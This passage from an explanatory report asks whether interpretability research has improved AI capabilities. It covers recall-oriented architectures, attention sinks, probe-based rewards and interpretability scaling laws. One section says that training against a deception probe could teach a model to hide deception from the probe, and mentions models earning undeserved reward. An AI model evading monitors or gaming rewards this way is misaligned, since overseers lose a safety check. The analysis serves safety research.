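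Yang and colleagues tested models of 1.3 billion parameters on finding a number hidden in a long text. At about 4,000 tokens, the delta rule alone succeeded 18.6% of the time, Mamba2 (Mamba's successor) 56.2%, and Gated DeltaNet, which combines the two, 92.2%. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's success rate fell to 29.6%, which helps explain why developers keep some full attention.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which gives each channel of the memory its own decay rate. The paper's model mixes these layers with full attention and has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. It outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe on every task evaluated. It also needed up to 75% less memory for past tokens and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

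These layers are now used at a much larger scale. According to *Kimi K3*, a technical guide from SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, 69 of K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. For a text of a million tokens, full attention in all 93 layers would need about 105 gigabytes of memory on each graphics processor. The 24 full-attention layers need about 27 gigabytes, and the other 69 layers add only 54 megabytes regardless of the text's length. Alibaba's Qwen models use a related layer, according to Doubleword's *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*.

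The recall test is also still in use. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026), which adapts gated delta attention to Google's TPU chips, trained two-layer models on a version of multi-query recall. Separate gates for each channel did substantially better than gates shared within four groups. In one setting the four-group version averaged 25%, but one of several runs reached 74%, so a designer who runs a small test like this only once can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

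### What the designers credit

In 2023 Lawrence Chan wrote that people had credited interpretability research with improvements before, but none, as far as he knew, had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He cited the bitter lesson and doubted that such gains would persist as models grew. After reading the Mamba paper, he called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities, and considered his earlier argument substantially weaker. He still gave interpretability little credit, because researchers had studied models on toy tasks long before, and Gu and Dao did not use the repeated random sequences with which Olsson and colleagues had identified induction heads.

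The papers themselves vary a great deal in what they take from interpretability:

| Work | Use of the induction-head research | Other origins |
|---|---|---|
| H3, Fu and colleagues | Motivates the layer and supplies a test | Linear attention, and a recall task from 2016 |
| Hyena, Poli and colleagues | Guides the choice of properties and supplies tests | H3 and GSS |
| Multi-query recall, Arora and colleagues | Cited as a reason to care about recall | Research on associative memory since 1969 |
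| Mamba, Gu and Dao | Motivates selection and supplies a test | Selective copying, and gates in recurrent networks |
| Gated DeltaNet, Yang and colleagues | Absent from the introduction, which cites *Zoology* on recall | The delta rule of 1960, DeltaNet and Mamba2 |
| Kimi Linear, Zhang and colleagues | Absent from the abstract | Gated DeltaNet |

The first four entries share contributors, so they are not independent endorsements. Christopher Ré of Stanford worked on H3, Hyena and *Zoology*, and Tri Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba. One enthusiastic group could account for most of the citations. The connection is also weaker in the papers closest to Kimi K3, which discuss recall as a familiar engineering problem. Induction heads may no longer matter to the designers, or the lesson may now be too well known to cite.

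Chan's judgement no longer holds if it means that architectures from this line of research stay small. The Kimi models are among the strongest with public weights, and K3's layers have kept their practical advantage at 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use anything similar. K3 shows that a line of research in which interpretability played a part has reached large models, but not that K3 would have been worse or arrived later without the work on induction heads.

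### Whether the same layers would have come anyway

Associative recall is a much older idea than induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace it to work by Willshaw and others in 1969 and to Hopfield's memory networks of 1982. They also say researchers were testing recurrent networks on an artificial version by 2014. DeltaNet, which applied the delta rule to linear attention, showed good associative recall in 2021, a year before the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Gu and Dao connect Mamba's selection to the gates in older recurrent networks, and mention earlier attempts to make the state-space update vary over time.

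Those earlier attempts lacked fast training methods more than they lacked ideas, and knowledge about induction heads would not have provided those methods. A computer can process a whole text at once as a convolution only if the update is the same for every token. Mamba's update depends on the token, so it needed a new algorithm for graphics processors. According to Yang and colleagues, DeltaNet received little attention until an efficient training algorithm appeared in 2024.

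Doubleword's post derives Kimi Delta Attention step by step from simple requirements, such as that a memory should be able to replace an outdated value, without starting from circuits. The derivation, like the post's title, suggests that the architecture could have been invented without findings about circuits. But a derivation written afterwards is weak evidence, because most inventions look obvious once someone knows which requirements to start from.

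Interpretability probably gave designers a reason to take associative recall, an old toy task, seriously. A new layer might fail on many artificial tasks, and most such failures have little effect on language modelling. Olsson and colleagues gave designers grounds to think that failures at recall would matter more. Arora and colleagues write that researchers adopted associative recall as a design tool because of such arguments, which is better evidence of influence than a passing citation.

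The head start may still have been short. *Zoology* appeared a year after H3 and identified the same weakness from errors on ordinary text. Recall was already known to matter by then, so this was not an independent discovery, but anyone comparing attention with more efficient alternatives would have had good reason to sort the errors eventually. A head start of several months seems plausible, but several years seems too long. If the finding brought a 1.2-fold gain forward by six months, its effect was much smaller than that of bringing the Chinchilla rule's 3.7-fold gain forward by the same amount. More efficient generation of long texts could be worth considerably more, but a compute-equivalent gain in training does not measure that benefit.

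The case therefore counts against the strongest form of the structural view, because engineers turned a mechanism into a working layer. But they relied on a behavioural test of whether a layer could recall what followed a token, and seldom needed to know which heads in a transformer performed the recall. Fu and colleagues came closest to copying the circuit, with a fixed shift to the preceding token. Selective memories then replaced much of that fixed construction with rules that depend on the input, as the bitter lesson would suggest.

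### Attention sinks

In many transformers, the main attention sink is the first token of a text, whatever that token is. The explanation lies in the formula for attention. A head gives each available token a score z and converts the scores into weights:

w_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and the head scores them all 0. Each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds an average of the whole text to the model's running total. If the head scores the first token 10 instead, that token gets about 96% of the weight. Training can then make the first token's contribution close to zero, so that the head adds almost nothing. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it.

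This explanation suggests what to change. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have an extra learned number s for each head in the denominator:

w_i = e^(z_i) / (e^s + Σ_j e^(z_j))

With s = 10 and every score at 0, the 1,000 real tokens share about 4% of the weight and no token receives the rest, so the head no longer needs a sink. The Qwen team uses *gated attention*, which multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token, so the model can switch the head off directly. According to SGLang, the full-attention layers in Kimi K3 also have an output gate.

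Understanding the mechanism leads to a design change much more directly here than it did for induction heads, because someone who knows why the sink exists can write the remedy in one line. How much the remedy helps is harder to determine. A gate also lets a model adjust each head's output from token to token, which might lower the loss even in a network without sinks, so a better score for gated attention would not show that sinks were harmful. Comparing a gate with a learned sink term in otherwise identical models would help separate the effect of this adjustment from the effect of removing sinks.

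Research on sinks fits the definition of mechanistic interpretability used here because it explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Some people would not count it, since plotting attention weights is enough to reveal a sink without tracing a circuit, but Barez and colleagues observe that the field's scope is still changing and can include studies older than its name. The resulting layers may not count as capability spillover, though. Much of the work on sinks aimed to make models cheaper to run on long texts, and an improvement that researchers were already seeking is not a side effect of trying to understand models or make them safe.

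## Whether internal features improve training and inference

A developer can use interpretability without changing a model's architecture. Once researchers can read a property from the model's activations, they can reward the model for it, use it to choose training data, or steer the model towards it. Since 2025, several groups, including the developer of the Qwen models, have published experiments of this kind. Some clearly improved a model, but most of the gains are narrow, and a simpler method often achieves much of the same improvement.

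### How a probe becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers, each gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring takes little work for a maths problem with a known answer, but much more for a biography, because somebody has to look up every claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, used probes to avoid most of this work in *Features as Rewards*. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters.

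They first had Gemma write long answers to factual questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, searched the web and marked each claim as supported or false. The researchers used these labels to train probes on Gemma's activations. With an invented error as an example, the method works like this:

1. Gemma writes that Marie Curie was born in Kraków. One probe picks out "Kraków" as a factual claim.
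2. A second probe reads the activations across the claim and estimates the probability that it is false. The researchers treat this estimate as the model's own uncertainty. They checked that it was well calibrated, so about 80% of the claims with an estimate of 0.8 should be false.
3. If the estimate is high enough, Gemma gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, withdraw or correct the claim, and writes several responses.
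4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each response. A third probe grades withdrawals and a fourth grades corrections, both from the frozen copy's activations.
5. The probe's grade, multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, becomes the reward. Training then adjusts Gemma, but not the frozen copy.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, suggests some reasons why a model does not use the information its activations contain about its errors. Models also write fiction, so Gemma may not identify whether the task calls for facts. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. The part of the network that checks a fact may have little influence on the part that states it. Nobody has yet established which of these reasons is right.

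### What the 58% consists of

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. It includes the probes, which keep running after training, and a choice among 32 attempts at dealing with each suspected error. For every 100 false claims by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | False claims avoided |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors by itself | 10 |
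| Corrections inserted into the answer prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and withdrawals resolve individual errors | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

Running the trained model without the probes would therefore give a reduction of only 10%. The original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of around 31%, so roughly half of the headline figure came from monitoring the model while it wrote.

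A withdrawal counts as a success even though the reader still doesn't learn where Curie was born. In one breakdown, the monitor caught 56% of the trained model's errors. Gemma corrected 22% of those, properly withdrew 36% and mishandled the rest. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it did not improve by avoiding factual claims.

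Most other abilities barely changed. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 26.3% to 27.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, although Goodfire advertises "no degradation on standard benchmarks". Gemma seems to have become more careful without becoming more knowledgeable. Greater reliability is good for safety, and customers will also pay for it, so the result counts partly as a safety gain and partly as a capability gain. It can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing how much more training an ordinary Gemma would need to become equally reliable.

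Using Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10 to choose the best of 256 corrections gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points lower than using the probes. This is good evidence that the activations contain information Gemma does not express in words. A stronger comparison would be with an ordinary reward model that reads only the text and learns from the same Gemini labels. The main results do not show whether the probes would be more accurate than such a model, although the probes cost about a ninetieth as much to run as Gemini with web search. Gemini also graded the final results, so Gemma may partly have learned what Gemini accepts. The researchers audited the grades by hand to reduce this risk.

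### From planning a run to steering it

Goodfire considers the experiment an early step towards what it calls "intentional design". In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, accepts that scaling laws help developers plan a training run but says they give no control over what the model learns once the run has started. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants intentional design to let them see what each example is about to teach the model and intervene before it learns the wrong thing.

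His example is a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's arithmetic and also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder and calculates a score for each feature:

score_j = average over tokens of a_j × (f_j · g)

Here a_j is the feature's activation, f_j is its direction and g is the gradient, which measures how a small change in the activations would change the loss. A large score, positive or negative, means that the example is highly relevant to that feature. In Goodfire's example, the features that stood out were for arithmetic, pirate speech, encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A suitable algorithm would then let the model learn only the arithmetic.

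If intentional design worked in general, it would undermine the structural view's second premise. Gradient descent now determines what a model learns from each example, and intentional design would let developers choose this instead. McGrath expects "a dramatically better return to scale", which would be a general capability gain. He also thinks the method is consistent with the bitter lesson, because it adds computation to training and does not hard-wire human ideas into the network.

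So far this is mostly a plan. McGrath admits that a developer could remove the pirate voice by ordinary means, such as writing maths examples without it, and that current techniques mainly shape simple behaviours. The hallucination experiment used probes to score answers in an otherwise standard training method, and did not select among parts of the gradient. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the idea. It sells Silico, a platform for "intentional model design", and announced its Series B funding round in February 2026. Replication by a group without a commercial interest would make its results more persuasive.

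### Whether training on a probe spoils it

Many safety researchers think developers should not train models on interpretability signals at all. Suppose a probe detects deception and training penalises whatever the probe detects. The model can lower the penalty by deceiving less or by representing deception in a way the probe misses. The probe stops detecting deception in both cases, so the developer may lose a safety check without noticing.

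The frozen copy in the hallucination experiment removes the most direct route to this failure. The reward depends on the copy's activations as it reads the finished text, so changes to Gemma's own activations can't raise the reward unless they change the text. Gemma could still learn to write corrections that earn undeserved reward, as models sometimes do with any reward. Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked by running them on the trained model's activations and then on the frozen copy's. Gemma corrected and withdrew about as many claims in both cases, though they made this comparison on only one training run.

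The probe that flags suspect claims also remained useful. In the trained model's answers with corrections inserted, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it found 56% of all false claims. But training never rewarded Gemma for evading this probe, so these results are only weak evidence of how well it would work if training did. The researchers think that more training might eventually stop the reward probes from working.

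Selecting among parts of the gradient is riskier, because it acts directly on the model in training. McGrath reports that simply removing the pirate direction fails, because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. Goodfire says it has methods that training has not bypassed so far. Critics answer that nobody can interpret every part of a gradient, so the model may still learn the unwanted behavior through the parts nobody understands.

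Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability techniques in training and a different set to test the result. This is a reasonable safeguard, but McGrath concedes that the most successful tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent things. If training changes a model so that those assumptions no longer hold, the tools reserved for testing may fail as well. Capability spillover could then reduce safety, because developers may be less able to rely on a probe as a check the more they train on it.

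### What 233 applications are for

The survey by Zhang and colleagues shows how much of the research aims at something other than safety. Its table has 233 entries, with some papers listed twice:

| Aim | Entries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 69 | Safety 35, fairness 15, persona 19 |
| Capability | 99 | Languages 21, knowledge 41, reasoning 37 |
| Efficiency | 65 | Training 27, inference 38 |

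About 70% of the entries come under capability or efficiency. This fits Baker's impression that more papers use interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, but the labels are broad. "Knowledge" includes ways to make a model forget dangerous information, and one study of toxic language counts as both alignment and capability. Of the 27 entries on efficient training, 16 involve no intervention on a model, including the 2022 paper on induction heads by Olsson and colleagues. The survey includes such work because it could help developers monitor training, for example by revealing progress that the loss does not show.

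Much of the efficiency research looks for computation a model can do without. *Pruning* removes parts of a network, such as layers whose output is almost the same as their input. *Quantisation* stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and engineers can save more memory if they know which layers tolerate it. Suppose 8 of a model's 32 equally large layers need 8 bits per number and the other 24 need only 4. The average is 5 bits, so the layers use 37.5% less memory than at 8 bits throughout.

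Some of these savings depend on knowing what a component does. For example, *retrieval heads* are attention heads that fetch information from far back in a text. Once engineers have identified them, they can limit the other heads to a record of a fixed number of tokens, which saves memory on long texts. But 28 of the 38 inference entries rely mainly on what the survey calls magnitude analysis, which usually means ranking components by a simple measurement such as the size of their activations. Engineers can do this without knowing what any component represents, and would probably have tried it without interpretability research, so even large savings from it are weak evidence of spillover.

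### Two results from the Qwen team

Zhang and colleagues seldom report the size of a gain or the baseline for comparison. Alibaba's Qwen team gives both in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes sparse autoencoders for seven of its models and several ways to use them in training.

The best capability result came from trying to stop *endless repetition*, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. Such loops are rare during reinforcement learning, so ordinary training gives the model few chances to learn to avoid them. The researchers found features that became much more active as a loop continued. Amplifying these features made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition. For each training question, the researchers then steered one of the model's attempts towards repetition to give it a bad example to learn from.

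All three models they tested repeated themselves much less than after ordinary reinforcement learning. They also improved on MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages:

| Model | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With steered bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.8% | 46.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.1% | 71.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.6% | 77.6% | 82.4% |

The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, scored almost 5 points higher than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is a capability gain, though perhaps not a gain in mathematical ability, since the model may just have given fewer answers that loop forever and never reach a result. Scores on other tests were mixed, and the same model did about a point worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning at following instructions. The experiment did not test whether repetitive answers made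 by a program that copies a sentence many times would work as well as the steered examples. The steered examples may have an advantage because they would look more like the model's own failures.

The team had first tried to steer models into producing good answers, which the models would then imitate. This failed because steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and made the text less fluent. Inducing a known fault is evidently easier than supplying a missing skill, which limits how much capability developers can gain this way.

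The best efficiency result concerned safety data for Qwen3-8B. The researchers looked for safety-related features that the existing examples did not activate, had a language model write new examples from descriptions of those features, and kept the ones that activated them. They compared different safety data added to the same general training examples:

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
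|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new without target features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With the targeted examples, the model came within a point of the accuracy it reached with 15 times as many existing examples. The whole improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often than with either of the other sets of 8,000 examples. The gain is therefore in helpfulness and data efficiency, although it was measured as safety. Choosing examples with varied wording might give some of the same benefit without using any features.

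The Qwen team also trained models not to switch unexpectedly into Chinese by penalising Chinese-language features in answers that should be in other languages. With the larger of two training sets, this feature penalty reduced the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that switched from 0.81% to 0.22%, compared with 0.53% for a rival penalty. It had hardly any advantage for Qwen3-8B, where the share fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, compared with 0.70% for the rival. The feature penalty did better against switches into Korean, reducing them in Qwen3-8B from 0.43% to 0.07%, compared with 0.23% for the rival.

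This method penalises activations in the model under training, which critics of training on probes warn against. The danger is smaller here because anyone can check the output for Chinese characters. A developer who suppressed a feature for deception could not so easily check whether the model still deceived.

### Steering a base model towards reasoning

A *thinking model* writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers make one from a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. They train the base model by reinforcement learning or by *distillation*, in which it learns from another model's written reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a thinking model's ability they could recover by steering its base model.

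A small sparse autoencoder sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, and a steering direction was learned for each kind in the base model. The two models then ran side by side. When they disagreed on the next token, the thinking model's activations determined which kind of reasoning to steer the base model towards. Otherwise, the base model continued without steering.

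The results depended on how the thinking model had learned to reason. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, steering recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and thinking models' accuracy on maths tests. For four distilled models, it recovered 11%. Steering raised the 32-billion-parameter base model's score on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the 97.2% scored by the version trained by reinforcement learning. On MATH500, a harder test, steering raised the base model's score from 61.1% to 81.8%, well short of the trained version's 95.8%.

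In the four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Tests on two of them, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, showed that the choice of direction mattered. Steering along random directions of the same length made the models perform worse than no steering. Steering towards a randomly chosen kind of reasoning recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that poorly fitted steering directions could also explain the low figure for distilled models.

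The increase from 69.5% to 95.5% is large, but it has no direct practical use because the method needs the thinking model at every step, and anyone who has that model can use it alone. Simpler methods also come close. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study in which very small trained additions to a network's weights recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. Zhang and colleagues report another in which a single trained steering vector matched full reinforcement learning. Both methods still require training, but neither needs a second model at run time.

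The finding could be more valuable for training, because if reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, developers might be able to teach it with far less computation. But they did not need to look inside models to suspect this. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with reasoning models if they get enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that base models already have much of the ability. Other researchers have found reasoning models producing solutions that their base models lacked, so the question is not settled. If interpretability contributes to a more efficient method, it may deserve credit only for confirming an idea that developers already had.

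### Persona vectors as protection during training

Anthropic's *persona vectors* are steering directions for character traits such as flattery. Starting from a description of a trait, the method produces one group of activations associated with the trait and one that is not, and the vector is the difference between their averages. Developers can subtract the vector from a model's activations to suppress the trait, or measure how far training examples lie along it to predict whether fine-tuning will strengthen the trait.

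*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, also describes adding the vector during fine-tuning. Suppose the training answers contain useful medical knowledge but flatter the user. A model normally becomes more flattering as it learns to imitate them. If the vector already supplies the flattery, training doesn't need to change the model's parameters as much to produce it. The developer removes the vector after training, and the model should have learned the medicine with less of the flattery.

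This is mainly a safety gain, although it could also let developers use good data they would otherwise have to discard. When the trait is visible in the text, it would be simpler to ask a language model to filter or rewrite the examples. Persona vectors have a clearer advantage when examples look harmless but still shift a model's character. But steering can have side effects. In one study cited by Zhang and colleagues, steering models towards joy made them less aware of privacy, and steering them towards anger made them more toxic.

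### Use in frontier models

None of this work provides evidence that a developer has used these methods to train a frontier model. Goodfire demonstrated feature rewards on another company's 12-billion-parameter model. The Qwen team comes closest because it builds large models, but its training experiments used models of at most 30 billion parameters. It does not report training its released models this way. Leading developers publish little about their training, and a developer that found a large gain would have good reason to keep it private, so their silence is only weak evidence that they do not use such methods.

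By contrast, the teams that developed the scaling laws soon used them to train GPT-3 and Chinchilla.

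## What it costs to apply each kind of finding to a large model

Following the Chinchilla rule takes a developer a few minutes of arithmetic, while tracing circuits in a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing. The structural view relies partly on this difference, which compares using one finding with discovering another. Researchers trained more than 400 models to find the Chinchilla rule, and an engineer who has read about induction heads can build the idea into a new layer without analysing any model.

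### The computing behind features and circuits

Much of the computing goes into training the tools. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a network, while a *transcoder* describes a step of the computation by predicting a multi-layer perceptron's output from its input, using a few features at a time. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature can also contribute to later layers, which makes circuits easier to trace but adds many more parameters to train. The last figure below comes from Barez and colleagues, and the others come from *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) and *CLT-Forge* (2026). The figures are only roughly comparable because they involve different chips.

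| Tool | Model it describes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | Gemma 2 9B | 4 |
| Five transcoders, all layers | Gemma 3 4B | 140 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Llama 3.2 1B | 141 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | A model with 9 billion parameters | Thousands |

The work takes more compute than a single training run. Training runs and searches for good settings on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 GPU-hours, twice as many as training the transcoders for all layers. The result is also incomplete, since the Llama transcoder left about a quarter of the variation in the perceptrons' outputs unexplained.

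Thousands of GPU-hours is a lot for a university group but not for a developer. Suppose the transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter model takes 4,000 hours on H100 chips running at half their peak speed, which is about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training such a model on 8 trillion tokens takes 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the transcoder would add less than 2% to the training compute. Barez and colleagues nevertheless call the method intractable for frontier models. The percentage could rise with scale if larger models represent many more features, and it doesn't include the cost of researchers' time.

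Beyond 100 billion parameters, running the model is itself an obstacle. Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, a release of sparse autoencoders for a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, includes databases of the text that most strongly activates each feature, because most independent researchers would struggle to run the model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes how engineers collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, as it processed 3 billion tokens. This took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours. A simpler method would have taken most of a week on the same machines.

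Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning. Goodfire does not report what the training cost or how much of the activations the autoencoder captured. The compressed activations from this one layer filled 33 terabytes, so saving every layer of a 60-layer model would take about 2,000 terabytes. Features from a single layer are evidently feasible to extract at this scale, but tracing a circuit through the whole model is a much larger job.

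Scaling laws have made some of this work cheaper. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) used them to choose settings for sparse autoencoders in their 2024 work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Researchers can also share trained tools, so only the first team has to pay for the training. Neuronpedia, a public library, lists autoencoders and transcoders for many open models. But each new model generally needs its own tools. The constants in the Chinchilla rule may also need refitting, but its general advice has remained useful from one model to the next.

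### Findings that are cheap to use

A probe adds almost no compute to running a model. In a model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 activations per token, a simple probe needs about 16,000 FLOP per token, while the model itself needs about 140 billion, over eight million times as much. Labelled examples are usually the larger expense. For Goodfire's hallucination probes, for example, Gemini had to look up claims to label them. Barez and colleagues describe probes as efficient and relatively robust, but say they often give only a coarse understanding.

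More informative tools can also take little compute. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) describes small add-ons that help a model put its internal directions into words. Training one for a model with 70 to 72 billion parameters took 9 to 15 hours on three GPUs.

Applying an architecture change to a large model requires no further analysis. Engineers may need to write software to run the new layer quickly, as they did for Mamba, but later teams can reuse it. The expensive part of interpretability is therefore the detailed study of a particular model. The findings most likely to improve capabilities are often much cheaper to apply, so high cost is a weaker reason to expect low spillover than it first appears.

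### What it takes to check a finding

Checking a scaling law's loss prediction requires only the loss already measured during training. That loss is not enough to tell whether a different model size would have been better, which helps explain why Kaplan's rule went uncorrected for two years.

Interpretability tests often need only modest computing. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training one autoencoder took about 12 hours on an H100, and most of the tests took between 5 and 40 minutes. Sometimes testing takes more computing than training, as with the self-interpretation add-ons, where evaluation took about 136 GPU-hours and training took an estimated 50 to 80.

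Knowing what a good result means is harder. Barez and colleagues recount the case of tiny, closely studied networks that had learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed an alternative, and a third found in 2025 that both were incomplete. Human explanations are also an unsafe standard for judging automated work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that an AI system's apparent agreement with them can hide deeper problems in the evaluation.

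A shared benchmark can at least show which methods work better than others. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers four tasks and five models. In one part, researchers locate a *causal variable*, an intermediate quantity the model computes, such as whether to carry a one in an addition. They can test a proposed location by replacing that part of the activations with values from a different problem. If the location is right, the answer should change as though only the carried digit had changed.

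In MIB, sparse-autoencoder features were no better for locating a known variable than individual neurons, which require no extra training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* similarly describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". The best method in MIB was *distributed alignment search*, which learns the relevant directions from examples of the variable. It works only when someone already knows what variable to look for, whereas researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to find things they have not thought of. The MIB result is therefore a good reason not to train a dictionary of features when the target is known, but it is weaker evidence against training one for exploration.

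The difficulty of checking explanations probably limits safety benefits more than capability gains. Someone who wants to rule out hidden goals in a model needs an explanation that is correct and fairly complete. An engineer with an idea for a layer can train one model with it and one without, then keep the one with the lower loss. The idea can work even if the explanation that inspired it was wrong. Capability spillover would therefore be larger relative to safety benefits while interpretability is unreliable, which contradicts the claim that the two rise strictly in proportion.

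### Whether findings carry over to larger models

A scaling law is useful because developers can fit it to small models and apply it to a large one. Some circuit findings also carry over, but less exactly. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models of many sizes. In 2024 Tigges and colleagues studied circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the same general algorithms tended to recur, even when different attention heads implemented them. An engineer can therefore learn about a mechanism from a small model, but has to find it again in a large model to edit or monitor it there.

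Even the largest of those models had about a thousandth of Kimi K3's parameters, and current models also differ in architecture. Many are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Barez and colleagues explain that this complicates circuit analysis because changing an activation can change which experts later layers use, so researchers cannot easily separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of the new routing. Some layers have 256 or more experts, which also leaves many more possible pathways to search. Steering vectors and knowledge editing have worked with varying success outside transformers, including in Mamba.

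The bitter lesson also applies here, since a larger model may learn a recurring mechanism well enough without a built-in improvement. Circuit research can show that induction is likely to appear in the next model, but only training runs at several sizes can show whether a better induction layer will still lower that model's loss.

### Guide Labs' scaling laws for interpretability

In August 2026 Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable language models, published scaling laws for interpretability itself. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, placed a *concept module* between the transformer and its output layer. It divides the final activations h into three parts:

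h = k + u + ε

Here k represents concepts from a library of more than 33,000, each with a human-readable label, u represents concepts the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts.

The researchers trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. They trained both kinds with and without the module, over a roughly thousandfold range of computation. For the models with the module, they measured how accurately it detected labelled concepts, how much k and u overlapped, how much of the output came from k and u, and how well the words each concept promoted matched its label. A language model graded the last of these from 1 to 5. They then fitted each measure m to the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

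m(N, D) = e ± (A/N^α + B/D^β)

The sign is plus for measures that should fall and minus for those that should rise. The formula has the same form as Chinchilla's, with a measure of interpretability in place of loss. All four measures improved with scale. Detection and separation depended mostly on model size, and the match with labels depended mostly on the amount of data, so no single way of splitting a budget between model size and data is best for all four.

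The researchers also fitted a simpler formula that used only total computation. They tested both on Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that was much larger than the models behind the fits:

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between k and u (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
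| Share of output from concepts (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match with labels, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a blog post on the results, describes the overlap as better than predicted, but that is true only of the simpler formula's prediction. The formula with size and data explained 94% of the variation in overlap among the small diffusion models, compared with 75% for the simpler one. However, the overlap in Steerling, a larger model, was two and a half times what the formula with size and data predicted.

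These laws give advice about design choices, which circuit diagrams rarely do, but the advice is about making a model interpretable. A developer who adds data to improve the match with labels may move away from the split that gives the lowest loss. To learn about capability, Madsen and colleagues had to fit loss separately. They predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling and measured 2.72. The error of 0.11 is about twice the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, although losses for diffusion models are not directly comparable with theirs.

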